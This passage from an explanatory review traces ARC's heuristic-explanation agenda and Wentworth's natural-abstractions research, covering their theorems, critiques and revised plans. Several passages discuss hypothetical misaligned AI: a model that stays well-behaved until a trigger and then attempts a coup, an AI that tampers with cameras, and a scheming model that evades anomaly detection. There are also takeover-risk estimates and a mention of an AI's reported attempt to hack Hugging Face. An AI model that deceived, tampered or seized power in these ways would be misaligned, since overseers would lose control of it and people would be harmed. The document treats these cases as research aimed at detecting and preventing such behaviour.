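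The algorithm's main weakness is depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that if it tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with L hidden layers, the squared error, relative to the output's variance, is at most a constant times (L/n)^K. Doubling the number of layers would then multiply this bound by eight when K is 3. In 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) announced a public contest to improve the method. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* said that ARC's algorithms "break down as the depth grows" and that even the work on random networks was incomplete. The contest began with networks of eight hidden layers of width 256 and offered at least $100,000 in prizes across its later rounds.

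Contestants may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithm to avoid sampling entirely. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a report on one entry, gives some evidence against this. It describes a mixture of three parts covariance propagation to one part sampling, which its developer says did better than either method alone on networks with 16 layers of width 1,024. This result is self-reported and comes from a single submission, and a better mechanistic algorithm could still beat it. ARC's expectation remains untested for deep networks.

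These results are the clearest progress in the agenda's history, since anyone can check the proofs and repeat the experiments. But they test only part of ARC's bet, because they show that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling when no explanation is needed. A network with random weights has learned nothing that an explanation could point out, and Neyman notes that the explanation, π, might as well be empty.

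### Networks that have learned something

ARC's first serious attempt at a trained network, also in 2025, used an MLP with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer of weights is random, and only the second is trained. Cumulant propagation should fail here because it drops the high-order cumulants, and training might produce weights that make those the largest. ARC instead approximates the network by a polynomial and puts the polynomial's coefficients into the explanation. The estimator then has to add up an infinite series built from those coefficients. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, the estimator has time to do this by brute force. For a layer that is merely large, ARC needed a more efficient way to find the terms that matter, and Neyman reported substantial but incomplete progress. He added that even a complete theoretical solution might be slower than sampling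 in practice.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also tried to explain very small networks in which every weight is trained. *AlgZoo*, which ARC released after Neyman's post, is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. It failed with the next largest it had worked on seriously, which had 432. ARC argued in *AlgZoo* that fully understanding networks with a few hundred parameters probably has to become easy before anyone can fully understand a language model with billions. The contest's ultimate goal is also to estimate the behaviour of trained networks, which its host, AIcrowd, calls "remarkably hard".

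ARC's current idea is to describe structure through compression. If a general estimator gets a network's unusual behaviour wrong, there should be a shorter description of the network that reflects the reason. Neyman sketched a strategy in which ARC first finds an estimator that works for every program that cannot be compressed efficiently. For any other program, the explanation would be its compressed form, and the estimator would be applied to that. Winer's example is AlphaZero, a system that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all of its weights, so a short program describes the network completely. But running that program means repeating the whole training. Winer therefore suggests that a useful explanation might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

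He also explains why ARC wants to watch a network during training instead of examining it afterwards. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient method can learn more from its code than from running it. If a network's weights could be scrambled in this way, examining them would be hopeless. Watching each piece of structure appear during training might avoid the problem. The plan therefore depends on access to training, which ARC does not control. David Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, pointed out that a company might train new models from an old base model whose training ARC never saw. As he understood ARC's position, this could make the plan fail unless the company agreed to start again.

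Winer called his own account of structure half-baked and said that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. He wrote that good toy examples would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". This was around June 2026, a few weeks after the paper on random networks, so he was not counting that result as an answer.

### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

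Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and published three posts between 30 April and 2 May 2025. While there, he had volunteered to write public accounts of ARC's plans, but he kept putting it off because he could never present Christiano's and Xu's views to their satisfaction. He thinks this difficulty is a big part of why ARC had written so little about its agenda. He also warned that his posts probably contained some serious misunderstandings. Still, he could not work out the plan in more than a year of full-time research, which suggests that much of it did not yet exist in a form that anyone could check.

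Matolcsi's doubts started with the no-coincidence principle. The Hadamard conjecture says that for every multiple of four, there is a square grid of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC looked for a simple argument and found none. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found yet, and Matolcsi thought this was an awkward belief to build an alignment agenda on. Christiano's view in 2026 was that people have eventually understood the surprising result of essentially every computational experiment. One unexplained conjecture is weak evidence against this, but nobody has a formal measure of simplicity, so it is hard to say what would count as a clear exception.

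Matolcsi worried most about which empirical regularities an explanation may take as given. It has to take some as given, such as the fact that GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama". But if it may also take as given that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, it can't be used to distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one. Matolcsi saw no principled way to decide which regularities to allow, and he noticed that his colleagues often postponed their hardest questions until they had solved this problem.

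Hilton answered in 2025 that he thought the best case for the research rested on a more limited goal, a formal theory of heuristic explanations that people could convincingly apply to neural networks. He expected such a theory to be useful for something, even if ARC had to revise its plans for using it. Matolcsi objected that this goal would run into the same problem. Hilton conceded that no realistic use in alignment could avoid it, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data. He still expected the problem to be easier to solve once ARC had a working definition of an explanation.

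Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its mind about what needs explaining. In 2025 it was prepared to take some logical facts as given, such as the value of a queen in chess. Christiano found that scary in retrospect, because ARC might have taken a model's honesty as given in the same way. ARC now intends to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. For example, it should be able to predict how much less often a chess program wins after losing its queen, and do so more accurately than by playing out many games. ARC still accepts unexplained empirical regularities in data from an unknown source, but it prefers the simplest set that is sufficient. A general claim that the model behaves well would not qualify, because it is about as complicated as the model itself.

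Under the revised plan, ARC still has to learn about the world from samples. Winer justifies this by arguing that training may have shaped a model's parameters to fool people, whereas nothing has shaped the rest of the world for that purpose. If the inputs follow a bell curve with an unknown centre, for example, ARC would use samples to estimate the centre and then calculate the model's average output mechanistically. The error shrinks with the number of samples at the same rate as in ordinary sampling, but starts from a lower level. Winer admitted that ARC had spent very little time on this part, though he thought it had become a series of well-defined technical questions. Christiano was also confident about it, and proposed leaving it until ARC can explain networks in purely computational settings.

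Matolcsi called another problem capacity allocation. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A good explanation of the two facts would mention gravity, so an algorithm that looks for good explanations might use its whole budget rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned, and run out before it reached any deception. One reader replied that training already faces a similar problem, since models have to memorize some facts and derive others, and that reducing the loss is enough to solve it. A suitable loss for explanations might do the same. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because training only has to find a model that performs well, whereas ARC needs a search that reliably explains scheming even if the explanation makes nothing simpler.

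Hilton broadly agreed that the task was daunting but still thought it promising. Christiano answered by changing the plan again. ARC now wants one explanation, about as large as the model, that covers everything the model has learned rather than a chosen set of facts. The estimator also gets a computing budget, which it can increase to work out unimportant details itself. Christiano believes this removes the need to allocate capacity within explanations, although ARC must still decide which facts about the data to model.

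This changes ARC's method and makes its foundational bet more demanding, because an explanation must now cover all of a model's structure instead of only the parts that matter for safety. Christiano acknowledged that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. But they also make failures easier to recognise, because if ARC cannot explain a chess program, it can no longer call the missing piece an empirical regularity.

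Teleological explanations, which explain an event by someone's goal, raise a different problem. People expect to find food in a shop because they assume that the staff want to stock the shelves and are able to, and much of the world would be impractical to explain any other way. But "the AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, and it is competent" explains the picture equally well whether the AI guards the diamond or tampers with the cameras. The same problem arises if the AI hires people or builds another AI to do the job.

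Hilton did not address this objection in his reply. Christiano agreed with the part about an AI that builds another AI, and responded by limiting what ARC promises. He said an aligned system might still fail to align its successors, just as it might fail at any other hard task, and that ARC would offer it the same techniques it offers human researchers. That is a reasonable limit for a research programme, but it does not answer Matolcsi's original question of how much of an explanation may rest on goals.

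In his third post, *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi considered a model that might behave perfectly until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number too large for anyone to factor yet, and then attempt a coup. Developers who don't know the factors can only build sets of test inputs in which the correct factors are astronomically unlikely to appear. Even a correct estimate of the danger would then be too close to zero to use in training.

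Hilton counted this among the objections that worried him most. He reported that Christiano still thought ARC could resolve it, but Christiano's 2026 reply dealt with Matolcsi's first post and did not discuss this objection. Neyman mentioned the same number in a note to his 2025 post and concluded that developers will need to describe sets of inputs that nobody can sample from, which restates the requirement without meeting it.

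Matolcsi also doubted that the estimates would be accurate. He imagined prompting ChatGPT with ten random words and estimating how often it would write at least 100 words ending in "I want to kill you". The model could arrive at that ending in countless unlikely ways. Combining even a few known causes can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 samples. If the properties are independent, the chance of all three is 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, it is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The true chance depends on how people write prompts, which even a perfect explanation of the model might not reveal. The 2026 result on rare events in random networks weakens his doubt that such estimates can work at all, but those networks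 had simple, fully specified inputs.

ARC responded to Matolcsi's objections to anomaly detection by stopping work on it for the time being. The method was central to the 2022 plan but is now optional. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi had argued, among other things, that a scheming model that finally attacks is acting for its usual reason, to gain power, so the method might detect nothing unusual. Winer wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned anomaly detection into a precise conjecture, that he could not begin to describe how it would work, and that he doubted whether anyone else at ARC could. Many of his colleagues remained optimistic, but the work was "mostly on the back burner".

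### What ARC thought of its chances in 2026

Christiano announced his return as executive director of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in the summer of 2026, most likely in late July or August. His personal website listed that title by 22 July, and in the announcement he alludes to an AI model's attempt, made public that month, to hack into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He planned to make ARC's research his main focus for the next six months. ARC is still small, with five full-time researchers listed, including Christiano but not Neyman or Xu.

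He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, do this for models trained on real-world data, and use the explanations for estimates that sampling could never provide. He puts the odds on finding explanations, the riskier half of the bet, below even but evidently well above 10%. The two estimates are consistent because ARC could be right about finding explanations and still run out of time or fail on real data.

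He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about 2% of its current level, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He considers that exceptional value for such a small group.

Matolcsi reported in 2025 that ARC's staff usually gave their ambitious plans a 10–20% chance of success. Christiano's figure is at the bottom of that range, but this does not show a loss of confidence. Matolcsi was summarising other people's views of a plan that ARC has since changed, and he did not mention a deadline or say whether success had to include all of the goals that Christiano lists.

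Matolcsi's own estimate was approximately zero. He knew this might sound overconfident, but said the stakes were so high that adopting a higher number out of caution would have obliged him to work at ARC. His figure is therefore better evidence of how unconvincing he found the plan than of its exact chances. He thought ARC was more likely to find a useful technique along the way, and named anomaly detection, which ARC has since set aside, as the most promising area.

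Christiano also wrote that because ARC is now making a specific technical bet, there is a significant probability that, if the bet fails, ARC will know within 6 to 12 months. Counted from his announcement, that is between early 2027 and late summer 2027. He did not name a result that would show whether the bet had failed. The closest thing to one is Winer's warning about toy examples. ARC has not reported any later progress on this problem on its blog, where Winer's overview is still the newest post.

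## Natural abstractions, 2021 to 2023: theory ahead of schedule, practice behind

ARC tries to explain whatever a network has learned. Wentworth wants to predict some of it in advance, from the structure of the world the network learned about. In April 2021 he announced a project to check whether this is possible, in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, which splits the hypothesis into three claims:

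- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds all the information that matters far away.
- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** many different kinds of learner arrive at roughly the same summaries.

Someone across the room from a spinning gear may care how fast it turns, and could work that out from any small patch of its surface. No other part of the gear reveals the exact motion of one atom, and the effects of that motion soon disappear in noise. People have a word for rotation speed but none for the motion of a particular atom, as human-compatibility predicts. If convergence also holds, an AI that learns about gears will have a concept of rotation speed too. Wentworth argued in a set of slides that something like this must often be true for science to work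 the way it does.

Some of the claims could be true and others false, and alignment depends mostly on convergence. For example, gears might have compact summaries that people use, while an AI tracks a mixture of rotation speed and temperature that nobody would recognise.

Wentworth planned to simulate a system in detail, calculate which information matters far away, and see how few numbers could represent that information. He could then compare the result with human concepts and with what trained networks use. But a direct calculation takes far too much computing power for any interesting system. His first shortcut, a linear approximation, did not work, so he turned to theorems that might narrow the search.

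### Two early theorems

The Telephone theorem is named after the children's game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose the message is two yes-or-no answers, and each player repeats the first correctly but flips the second 10% of the time. After 20 players, the first answer is still correct. The second matches the original about 50.6% of the time, hardly better than a coin toss, so players further down the line can learn almost nothing about the original answer from it.

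In general, let X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → … be a chain in which each variable depends only on the one before. The information that later variables carry about X₀ can only shrink, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Once it has, for large t and any k,

P(X₀ | X_t) ≈ P(X₀ | X_{t+k})

Here P(X₀ | X_t) is the best prediction of X₀ anyone can make from X_t. In the game, the 100th player and the 1,000th would make nearly the same guess about the original message, because any information that survives that long gets passed on almost perfectly. Wentworth concluded that the search for abstractions could focus on conserved quantities, such as the energy of a gas. He hoped to apply this to neural networks by treating their computations as the chain.

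Abstractability is the claim that the surviving information is small, which the theorem doesn't show. If every player repeated both answers faithfully, the theorem would still hold, but the "summary" would be the whole message.

The other result generalises a theorem that Koopman, Pitman and Darmois proved in the 1930s. If a researcher measures people's heights and assumes that they follow a bell curve, the number of people, the sum of their heights and the sum of the squared heights are all she needs from the data to estimate the curve's centre and width. This is true whether she measures 100 people or a million. Koopman, Pitman and Darmois showed that, under some technical conditions, only distributions of a particular form, called the exponential family, allow a complete summary that stays short as the data grow.

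Wentworth extended this to systems whose parts affect each other, provided that each part interacts directly with only a few others. Let X stand for all the parts and Θ for the hidden parameters that govern them. If a short summary of X captures everything X reveals about Θ, then

P(X | Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp(U(Θ) · Σᵢ gᵢ(X)) · h(X) · (a few exceptional factors)

Each gᵢ depends on only a few neighbouring parts and gives their contribution to the summary. U(Θ) weights those contributions, h(X) does not depend on Θ, and Z(Θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. In a gas, the contributions are energies and the temperature sets their weight. Distributions of this form are relatively easy to work with. Wentworth hoped to prove that natural abstractions always lead to them, which would have brought an efficient algorithm closer.

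Neither theorem mentions a learner. They bear on whether systems have compact summaries, and leave open whether people or neural networks use them.

### The 2021 plan and its first year

In *The Plan*, Wentworth proposed to first clear up basic confusions about agency, such as what it would mean for a bacterium or a trained network to have a goal. He would then work on "ambitious value learning", building an AI that correctly learns human values and acts on them. His better-than-even odds depended on his prediction that within about five years the field would go from not knowing what questions to ask to having a general roadmap and set of tools.

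He wanted one of those tools to work like a thermometer for abstraction. Given a simulated environment or a trained model, it would extract the natural abstractions and present them in a standard form. Researchers could then check whether a model has a concept of a tree, or of human values. He hoped to have efficient algorithms ready to demonstrate in the first half of 2022. Engineers would then apply them to interpretability while he worked on other things.

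This milestone specified both a product and a date. Wentworth also expected most of the effort to go into closing the theory-practice gap, which meant turning a correct theorem into a method for real systems. He thought only the first few applications would be very hard, as with the first transistors. He would keep to this strategy unless human-level AI was only 18 to 24 months away, about the time he thought he would need to assemble the best available solution.

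The algorithms did not arrive on time. In his December 2022 update, Wentworth reported that theory had gone considerably faster than he expected and that crossing the gap between theory and practice had gone mildly slower. He had privately estimated eight years, about three for the core concepts and five for the gap, and he now thought seven years remained.

His only practical results were the failure on the Game of Life and the more successful experiment to find a "local" version of natural abstractions in an image-generating network. He had spent less time than planned on both theory and practice because he had accepted almost every invitation to a conference or workshop and had trained new researchers. By the end of the year he again considered theory the bottleneck, since an experiment takes days or weeks and a round of theory takes much longer.

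Wentworth warned that fast progress in theory with slow progress in practice can be a sign that a theory no longer matches reality. He thought the differences from his forecast were too small to worry about much yet.

His warning soon looked more serious. In the same update he reported a satisfying proof that natural abstractions take the exponential form in Bayes nets, which are systems of variables linked by direct influences. He had wanted this connection from the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, and he planned to build the algorithms it implied next. By March 2023 he had told reviewers that the proof was wrong, and he put the chance that the statement itself was false at 80%. The agenda had lost one of its main results of 2022 and the basis for its next algorithms, so theory was not as far ahead as the update suggested.

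In the same update, Wentworth explains why he no longer treated human values as the only target. He had paid little attention to corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down, because it looked to him like a collection of tricks rather than a coherent concept. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), helped change his mind by suggesting that an AI might arrive at the concept if it imagined being prone to mistakes and considered how it would want an AI it built to behave. A reader objected that this was circular, because if corrigibility is not a natural concept, AIs will align the systems they build in some other way, and there will be no examples to learn it from.

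Wentworth now counted corrigibility as a possible target, though he did not adopt it. His foundational bet stayed the same. But the choice of target now depended on what an AI's own concepts can express, so he needed the missing instrument even to make that choice.

He also gave a 40% chance that within one to two years, alignment researchers would mainly be working on decoding the internal language of neural networks.

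### The March 2023 review by Chan, Lang and Jenner

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long review of the agenda in March 2023. They had discussed it with Wentworth and shown him a draft. They also wrote out formal versions and proofs of both early theorems, but left a few technical conditions to settle in the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois case. Wentworth had published detailed sketches about a year and a half earlier, and nobody had completed them.

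The reviewers' main concern was that the claims went further than the theorems. Wentworth had called the core theory 80% finished, and had written as if theorems had basically proven that the world has low-dimensional summaries. The reviewers also expected such summaries to exist, but said the theorems didn't prove this. Wentworth agreed that he had been "a bit overexcited". In physics, a few numbers are usually enough to describe the quantities that a system conserves, and he had assumed that this held more generally.

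They also objected that the theorems describe what happens at infinite distance. The speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise would hide it from an observer in another galaxy, along with most of the things people have words for. Wentworth agreed with this too, and said he had been working on finite systems for a couple of months. He later conceded to one of the reviewers that the finite case was harder than he had expected when he wrote most of the posts under review.

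Another gap, more important for alignment, is that the theorems measure how much information one thing contains about another, but not how hard that information is to extract. A well-encrypted message contains all the information in the original but is useless without the key. Similarly, two minds could hold the same information about trees in forms that neither could translate into the other's. The hope that shared concepts will make AI easier to understand depends on translation being fairly easy. Wentworth said this problem had been his main work for the previous month.

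He resisted the reviewers' fourth theoretical objection, which was that the answer depends on how the system is divided into variables. In their example, two particles on a line are always on the same side of zero. If the variables are the particles' positions, either one can be used to infer which side the other is on, so that information is redundant and might count as an abstraction. Physicists often describe such a pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles instead. In the example, knowing one of those two numbers doesn't help predict the other, so the redundancy disappears.

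Wentworth replied that the right division comes from physics. Things mostly affect their immediate surroundings, so a variable that mixes five distant patches of space makes no sense. He thought the remaining freedom to redescribe each patch made no difference. A physicist who commented on the review said that researchers on a similar problem in quantum mechanics also rely on locality. But one of the reviewers pointed out that a centre of mass is a reasonable variable even though it can combine a great many particles. Many small local changes can also add up to one that mixes the whole system.

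Locality rules out some absurd choices, which partly answers the objection. It helps less inside a neural network, where it is unclear which activations belong together.

The reviewers also worried that there had been no major experiment almost two years after the project's announcement. Experiments were the original reason for developing the theory, and in April, September and December 2021 Wentworth had sounded optimistic about running some soon. Interpretability researchers had found evidence for and against the convergence claim. Different image networks often learn similar features, but Chan, with Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda, had found that networks trained on a mathematical task could learn different representations even with the same architecture and data order.

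Wentworth answered that he ran experiments when they would help him find the right theory, and that he was not trying to produce an impressive, defensible proof. He had run some simple checks in the summer of 2022 on networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. He said he had a lot of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though some of it was not in a form outsiders could assess. This explains his priorities but does not answer the criticism, because readers had no published test of a claim he regarded as mostly empirical, and the 2021 plan had led them to expect the tools to run one.

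Wentworth gave a similar answer to complaints about his informal style. He thought that academics often add formal detail too early just to make their work defensible, and that researchers should wait until the right definitions are clear. The reviewers shared some of his dislike of academic habits, but one thought more precision would help him reach true results faster. The failed proof is some evidence for the reviewers' side, because writing it up in full might have exposed the error before he planned algorithms around it.

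The reviewers were milder about alignment itself. They identified four ways the agenda could help: showing how hard alignment is likely to be, defining what it means for an agent to have values, providing a test for good definitions of concepts such as "agency", and improving interpretability. They found these plausible but doubted that the current theory was the best way to achieve them. Measure theory underlies probability, for example, but people can do a lot of useful probability without it. "Agency" and "modularity" also look more like mathematical ideas than like physical objects such as trees or gears.

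Wentworth replied that people see the need for a theory of abstraction only after they have tried and failed to solve these problems many times. That may be true, but an outsider can't judge the claim without spending years on the problems.

### Nate Soares's review

Nate Soares of MIRI published a shorter and harsher review soon afterwards. He had come up with much the same idea independently years before and hoped that Wentworth would get further with it. He had once questioned Wentworth through about 36 hours of delayed travel. He concluded that Wentworth had good intuitions but oversold his technical results.

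Soares concentrated on a later theorem about redundant information. One way to picture it is to erase everything about one window in a large collection, fill the gap with a guess based on all the others, and repeat this many times with windows picked at random. The information that survives, such as a typical size or tint, might be what people mean by "window". According to the theorem, once someone knows this information, nothing else about the collection helps to predict windows far enough along an infinite sequence.

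Soares tried to build small examples to understand this and found that the theorem requires infinitely many variables. He also found a case where the amount of shared information at infinity was not the limit of the amounts in ever larger finite collections, so the theorem might not hold even approximately for a large finite collection. He objected that there are "only finitely many windows". He thought someone could probably repair the theorem and said he would like to see it done.

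His other criticism was that the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumes that a short summary of the data exists, which he thought came close to assuming the conclusion. Wentworth had been relying on a weaker condition, that the hidden parameters are few, which isn't enough to guarantee such a summary. For example, the centre of a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is a single number, but no short summary of a large sample captures everything the sample reveals about it. When Soares explained the problem privately, Wentworth agreed that it was a big gap in the theorems and that he had not been paying enough attention to it.

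In a comment on the published review, Wentworth wrote that the conversations took place when his estimate of how widely the mathematics applied was at a peak. He said he had underestimated the difficulty of finite systems, but doubted this explained all of the disagreement. Another commenter, who asked him about his progress roughly once a month, said he had never felt misled, because Wentworth had always told him the mathematics was not yet robust. People who spoke to Wentworth regularly seem to have had a more accurate picture than those who read his posts, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the written record.

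Soares also suspected that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit a vast number of natural abstractions, a problem that better theorems about windows would not solve. Which abstractions a mind used would then depend on its architecture, training and goals, so abstractability could be true even if convergence were false. Another reader made the related point, in a comment under the longer review, that a claim about what all minds learn needs a theory of what they can learn, and from how much data and computation.

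Wentworth conceded to his reviewers that the finite case, the size of the summaries and the problem of translation were still unsolved. Natural latents, his later formal version of natural abstractions, were partly meant to handle approximation.

### The plan at the end of 2023

Wentworth made his fullest case for the link to alignment in the 2023 version of *The Plan*, published that December. His preferred outcome was now to understand abstraction well enough for reliable interpretability, look through an AI's concepts for a good target, and rewrite the AI's internals to pursue it, a step he calls "retargeting the search". This is only one possible path, and he still works on bottlenecks that many plans share. He compares working on these bottlenecks to trying to build a solid-state amplifier in 1940, when it would have made sense to get good at making prototypes quickly and measuring the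 fields and charges inside them, whatever design eventually worked.

He argues that abstraction is a bottleneck of this kind. Interpretability researchers often treat single neurons, or directions in activation space, as the units that represent concepts, because they are easy to measure. These units then turn out to respond to several unrelated things. Wentworth blames the choice of units and thinks researchers have to discover the ones the network itself uses. The same difficulty appears in the study of agents. To recognise a bacterium in a physics simulation as something that copies itself, a program needs a definition of "copy" that tolerates small differences, which sounds to him like 80% of the problem.

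He had run into this difficulty in an experiment a few years earlier, when he searched for a simple statistical model inside a set of equations that describe how *E. coli* bacteria move in response to chemicals. The results were extremely unstable because his definition left too much undetermined. He took this as a sign that the obvious definitions of an agent leave out constraints that people's intuitions rely on. One of these may be that the variables inside an agent have to correspond to things around it.

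He has also said that shared concepts would not be enough for alignment. Even if networks learn human concepts, he gives only about a 10% chance that ordinary training with rewards and repeated fixes will produce alignment. Human raters make systematic mistakes, and a system that learned to maximise their ratings would exploit those mistakes.

The 2023 plan has one line of research on which structures in the world are natural abstractions and another on which structures inside a trained network are its natural units. In 2021 Wentworth had hoped to answer the second question with "selection theorems", which would show what properties evolution or training tends to produce. By 2023 he thought singular learning theory had the right conceptual picture, though he was not yet convinced by all of its measures. This change of method moved him closer to developmental interpretability.

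He hoped the two lines of work would together produce a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures in a trained system come to match natural abstractions in its environment. Such a theorem would address convergence directly, which the early theorems did not. It would probably also make possible a "pragmascope", an instrument much like the thermometer of 2021. Two years earlier he had hoped to demonstrate algorithms for such an instrument within months, but now it depended on a theorem he did not have.

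This version makes a good case that some theory of abstraction would help with alignment, but it does less to answer the reviewers' doubt about whether Wentworth's own theory was on course to do so. Their objection about the choice of variables also reappears in this version as one of his central open questions, because he cannot yet say what a network's natural units are.

Wentworth was already considering releasing products as another way to test his hypotheses. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, a 2023 dialogue about his application for a Long-Term Future Fund grant, his evaluator recalled that he had asked for money to continue the research and perhaps to release such products.

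## Natural abstractions since 2024: attempts to put the theory to use

Wentworth thought the biggest fault in his earlier mathematics was its poor handling of approximation. The early theorems were exact statements about infinite systems. By the end of 2023, he and David Lorell thought they had basically solved the problem with a new definition, the natural latent, and they then tried to build something with it.

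### Two conditions and a coin

A latent variable is something a learner doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe. Suppose a box holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one landing heads 80% of the time and the other 20%. Someone draws a coin, flips it ten times, and then flips it ten more times. Call the two batches of flips X₁ and X₂, and the kind of coin Λ. In the version that Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, presented, Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

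- **Mediation:** for someone who knows Λ, neither batch helps to predict the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy:** either batch alone is enough to work out Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) and H(Λ | X₂) are both close to zero. H is entropy, the uncertainty about Λ that remains after seeing the batch.

The kind of coin meets the first condition exactly and nearly meets the second. A person who sees one batch and guesses from the majority of flips will be wrong about 2% of the time. The remaining uncertainty averages about 0.065 bits, compared with one bit before any flips. With batches of 100 flips, the guess would be wrong about once in 75 billion times.

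Either condition is easy to meet without the other. A complete record of the first batch mediates, because someone who has it can learn nothing more about that batch from the second. But nobody could reconstruct the record from the second batch. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the opposite case with a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. In two batches of 1,000 flips, the same side will be more common in both about 98% of the time, so knowing which side is more common is nearly redundant. It does not mediate, because even when we know that heads is more common, 90% heads in the first batch still predicts about 90% in the second.

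Allowing approximation matters even in examples this simple. Either kind of coin in the box can produce any sequence of flips, so nothing informative about one batch follows with certainty from the other, and the two batches have no natural latent under the exact definition.

The main theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latents, Λ_A and Λ_B. Both latents mediate. If Alice's is also redundant, Bob's latent determines it, whatever Bob's latent is. Each batch alone reveals Λ_A, and any information the batches share has to pass through Λ_B. The errors simply add up:

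H(Λ_A | Λ_B) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ_B) + H(Λ_A | X₁) + H(Λ_A | X₂)

The first term on the right is the information the batches still share once Bob's latent is known, which is zero if his latent mediates perfectly. With ten flips per batch, the bound is 0 + 0.065 + 0.065 = 0.13 bits. Even if Bob thinks in terms of the factory that minted the coin, his latent must nearly determine which kind of coin it is.

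No weaker condition would guarantee this. Bob could memorise the first batch and use it as his latent, since the first batch mediates. Alice can then be sure of a translation only if the first batch determines her latent. The same argument applies to the second batch, so each batch must determine her latent on its own, which is the redundancy condition.

This theorem improves on those of 2021 because it covers finite systems and has implications for learners. It also assumes away some of the earlier difficulties. Alice and Bob must agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂, an assumption that Lawrence Chan and his fellow reviewers had questioned in 2023. The theorem shows that a translation exists, but not that anyone can compute it. Many systems also have no natural latent, even an approximate one.

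The theory also requires the learners to make exactly the same predictions. Wentworth and Lorell had found cases in which two learners' predictions are almost identical by a standard measure, but the theory's conditions do not guarantee a shared latent. One reader doubted that networks trained on somewhat different data would differ in the way these cases require. Wentworth acknowledged the gap but thought that other versions of the theory partly avoided it.

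Another reader described how the theorem might help with alignment. An AI could learn about things its owner can't see, and the owner could read the quantity she cares about from the AI's latent. But people often care about things that ordinary sensors do not determine. In ARC's example of a diamond in a vault, a fake diamond looks the same as the real one on every camera.

### An image editor and a fluid simulator

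In late 2023 Wentworth and Lorell began working on the gap between theory and practice. They planned to build a product and learn from its users how well the theory worked. They chose an image editor that would find natural latents inside a standard image-generating network and let people change them. If those latents matched human concepts better than the variables in earlier tools did, an edit would feel like changing a thing in the picture.

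They tried to "speedrun" the gap by taking the easiest and crudest option at every step. They thought this probably wouldn't work but expected to learn something. After three to four months, the editor did not work very well, and they had learned very little from it. Wentworth called the project "a pretty major mistake". They may have learned so little because every component was a shortcut, so a bad result could have come from any of them or from the theory.

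His answer to a reader also changes the meaning of an earlier result. In 2022 he had reported that calculating "local" natural abstractions in an image network worked quite well. That network was small and trained on handwritten digits, and he now said the editor had worked about as well but was held to a higher standard. In 2022 he was satisfied if an edit moved anything in any natural way, whereas the editor was supposed to do things like move one person's head.

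The pair then switched test cases and spent several weeks on fluid mechanics. Programs that simulate fluids can't follow every molecule, so a person has to decide which summaries to track at each scale. A program that found those summaries by itself could make existing simulators obsolete, and it would test the theory on an ordinary physical system. The work produced nothing notable. By the end of 2024 they were working on another project with an image generator, but they gave no details about it.

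They made more progress on theory. They extended natural latents to an idealised learner that considers every computable hypothesis, applied this to the meaning of words, and proposed a model of an agent, which settled Wentworth's most pressing questions about what kind of thing human values are. One reader reminded him of his own warning from 2022 that when theory advances quickly and practice slowly, the theory may have lost touch with reality. Wentworth replied that moving from theory to practice had been about as difficult as he expected. He worried more about the opposite mistake of relying on findings about today's networks that will not apply to future ones.

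Several readers questioned the choice of image generators over language models. Wentworth wants to learn about patterns in the physical world, such as dogs and people, and thinks pixels are much more directly connected to a dog than the word "dog" is. A critic answered that pixels are messy, while much of the work of abstraction has already been done in text. Wentworth said that this work was what he wanted to understand. Another reader thought networks probably follow much the same laws when learning from either kind of data, which would make the choice less important than either side supposes. Images seem reasonable for Wentworth's purpose, but using them leaves his methods untested on language models, which most interpretability researchers study.

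Wentworth's outlook had worsened since two years earlier, when he had described theory as ahead of schedule. He had largely given up hope that alignment research would soon settle on shared foundations and speed up, and he now put the chance of a good outcome below 50%. He and Lorell estimated that they needed to be three to four times as productive to be basically on track. Wentworth thought this was possible because he believed that working with Lorell had already brought a threefold gain.

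### A prize, a proof and a counterexample

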